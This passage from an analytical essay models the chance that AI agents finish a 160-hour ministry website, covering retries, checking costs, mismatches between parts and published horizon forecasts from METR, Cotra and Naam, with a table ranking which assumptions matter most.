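Suppose the same is true of the 20-hour parts. Under a constant hazard, 29% of first attempts fail, so about 20% of parts are impossible for this agent. Even with perfect checks and two retries, the chance of a complete website falls from 82% to 17%. Under the Weibull curve, it falls from 67% to 10%. Further retries would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures are permanent.

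The agents' work is still useful if a developer takes over the parts that fail three times. On average there would be about 1.6 such parts under a constant hazard and 2.0 under the Weibull curve, or 31 to 40 hours of human work instead of 160. So a team of agents that rarely finishes the website alone can still do most of it, but the developer needs a way to tell which parts are faulty.

### What the checking costs

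Checks take time, and this limits which jobs are worth giving to agents. Let g be the price of an agent's attempt and v the price of checking it, each as a fraction of what a person would charge to do the work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a perfect check accepts only sound work, and agents retry until one succeeds, the expected cost as a fraction of the human price is

(g + v) / p

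Agents are therefore cheaper than a person only if g + v is less than p. If an attempt costs 10% of the human price and a careful review costs 20%, the eight-part website costs 42% of the human price under a constant hazard and 47% under the Weibull curve.

Having agents attempt the whole website each time costs 4.8 times the human price under a constant hazard and about 1.5 times under the Weibull curve. Even if tokens were free, reviewing the failed websites would still cost 3.2 times the human price under a constant hazard and about as much as hiring the developer under the Weibull curve.

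A longer horizon helps more than cheaper tokens because it reduces the number of both attempts and reviews. An automatic test also helps because it brings v close to zero. But the formula assumes that every part eventually succeeds. If a part is impossible, the cost has no limit, so the ministry should decide in advance when a person will take over.

### Parts that must fit together

The parts of the website also affect one another. If the agent writing the eligibility rules counts a couple as one household and the agent writing the payment system counts them as two, each part can pass its own check while some families receive the wrong amount.

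The parts built by eight agents form 28 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of a mismatch that nobody notices, the chance of no such mismatch is 0.99^28, or about 0.75. With perfect checks on the separate parts and two retries, this risk lowers the chance of success from 82% to 62% under a constant hazard, and from 67% to 50% under the Weibull curve.

Two teams of four with a single link between them have only 13 pairs that can go wrong. The multiplier is then 0.88, which gives 72% and 59%. This improvement requires a website whose parts fall into two nearly separate groups.

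The result is sensitive to the mismatch rate, which nobody seems to have measured for projects like this. At a mismatch rate of 5% per pair, the multiplier is 0.24 for eight connected agents and 0.51 for the two teams.

### Waiting for better agents

The ministry could also wait. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, horizons at every level of reliability will grow at the same pace. METR expects something like this, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

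A single agent has a 50% chance of finishing the website once its 50% horizon reaches 160 hours. That is two doublings, or about seven months, away. Under a constant hazard, a 90% chance requires a 50% horizon of about 1,050 hours, which is 17 months away. Under the Weibull curve, it requires about 3,700 hours, which is 24 months away. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the three waits become about 14, 33 and 46 months.

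By the same arithmetic, two retries with perfect checks are equivalent to 14 months of progress under a constant hazard and 12 under the Weibull curve. But the checks have to be very good. If they catch only 40% of faulty parts, a single agent on the Weibull curve is more likely to succeed today (20% against 9%).

The pace could also increase. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But Naam argues that the horizon for OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a ministry that plans by the benchmark trend will expect its website too soon.

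### Published forecasts on the same scale

Most published forecasts give a horizon rather than the chance of finishing a particular project, but the curves can convert one into the other. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

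The benchmark extrapolation that Naam criticises gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. The table shows what each horizon implies for one agent working on the 160-hour website.

| Published figure | Success under a constant hazard | Success under the Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
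| Cotra's 20th percentile (50% horizon of 15 hours) | 0.06% | 6% |
| Cotra's median (50% horizon of 24 hours) | 1% | 11% |
| Cotra's 80th percentile (50% horizon of 40 hours) | 6% | 20% |
| Benchmark extrapolation cited by Naam (80% horizon of 26.7 hours) | 26% | 52% |
| Naam's figures for real work (80% horizons of about 9 and 12 minutes) | practically zero | practically zero |

The illustrative agent is at the optimistic end of Cotra's range, which METR's results have roughly reached. The last two rows differ far more than Cotra's percentiles do, so uncertainty about the kind of work matters more here than uncertainty about the pace of progress. Naam's low figures may partly reflect impossible requests, which the ministry presumably would not make. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

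### Which assumptions matter most

The baseline for the ranking below is a project split into eight parts, with perfect checks, two retries and no mismatches. It succeeds 82% of the time under a constant hazard and 67% under the Weibull curve. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Change | Success (constant, Weibull) | Experiment that would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark horizon applies to this project | The horizon is 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison for OpenAI | practically zero for both | Time people on a sample of the ministry's own tasks and run the agent on the same ones. |
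| Checks catch every faulty part | They catch 40% | 17%, 9% | Have experts examine a random sample of the parts that passed. |
| Every part is possible for the agent | Two-thirds of failures are permanent | 17%, 10% | Run the agent many times on each sample part and count the parts that always fail. |
| The human times behind the horizon are right | They are 2.3 times too long, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered | 23%, 28% | Time more people on the longest benchmark tasks, and include those who give up. |
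| Parts that pass separately also fit together | 1% of pairs have an unnoticed mismatch | 62%, 50% | Have separate agents write pairs of parts, then test each pair together. |
| The hazard is constant | It falls within the task, with a k of 0.6 | 67% instead of 82% | Stop the agent at a verified midpoint and compare it with a fresh agent on the rest. |

The order depends on how large a change seems plausible in each row. At a mismatch rate of 5% per pair, success would fall to 19% or 16%, and the fit between parts would matter about as much as the checks. The table omits the doubling time because it changes the date of success but not today's forecast.

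The ministry could test agents on work like its own instead of relying on a benchmark curve. Suppose it runs an agent once on each of 20 representative parts of about 20 hours each, and 15 succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate per part is still wide, at roughly 51% to 91%. With perfect checks, two retries and no permanent failures or mismatches, the chance of finishing the website would then be between 37% and 99%.
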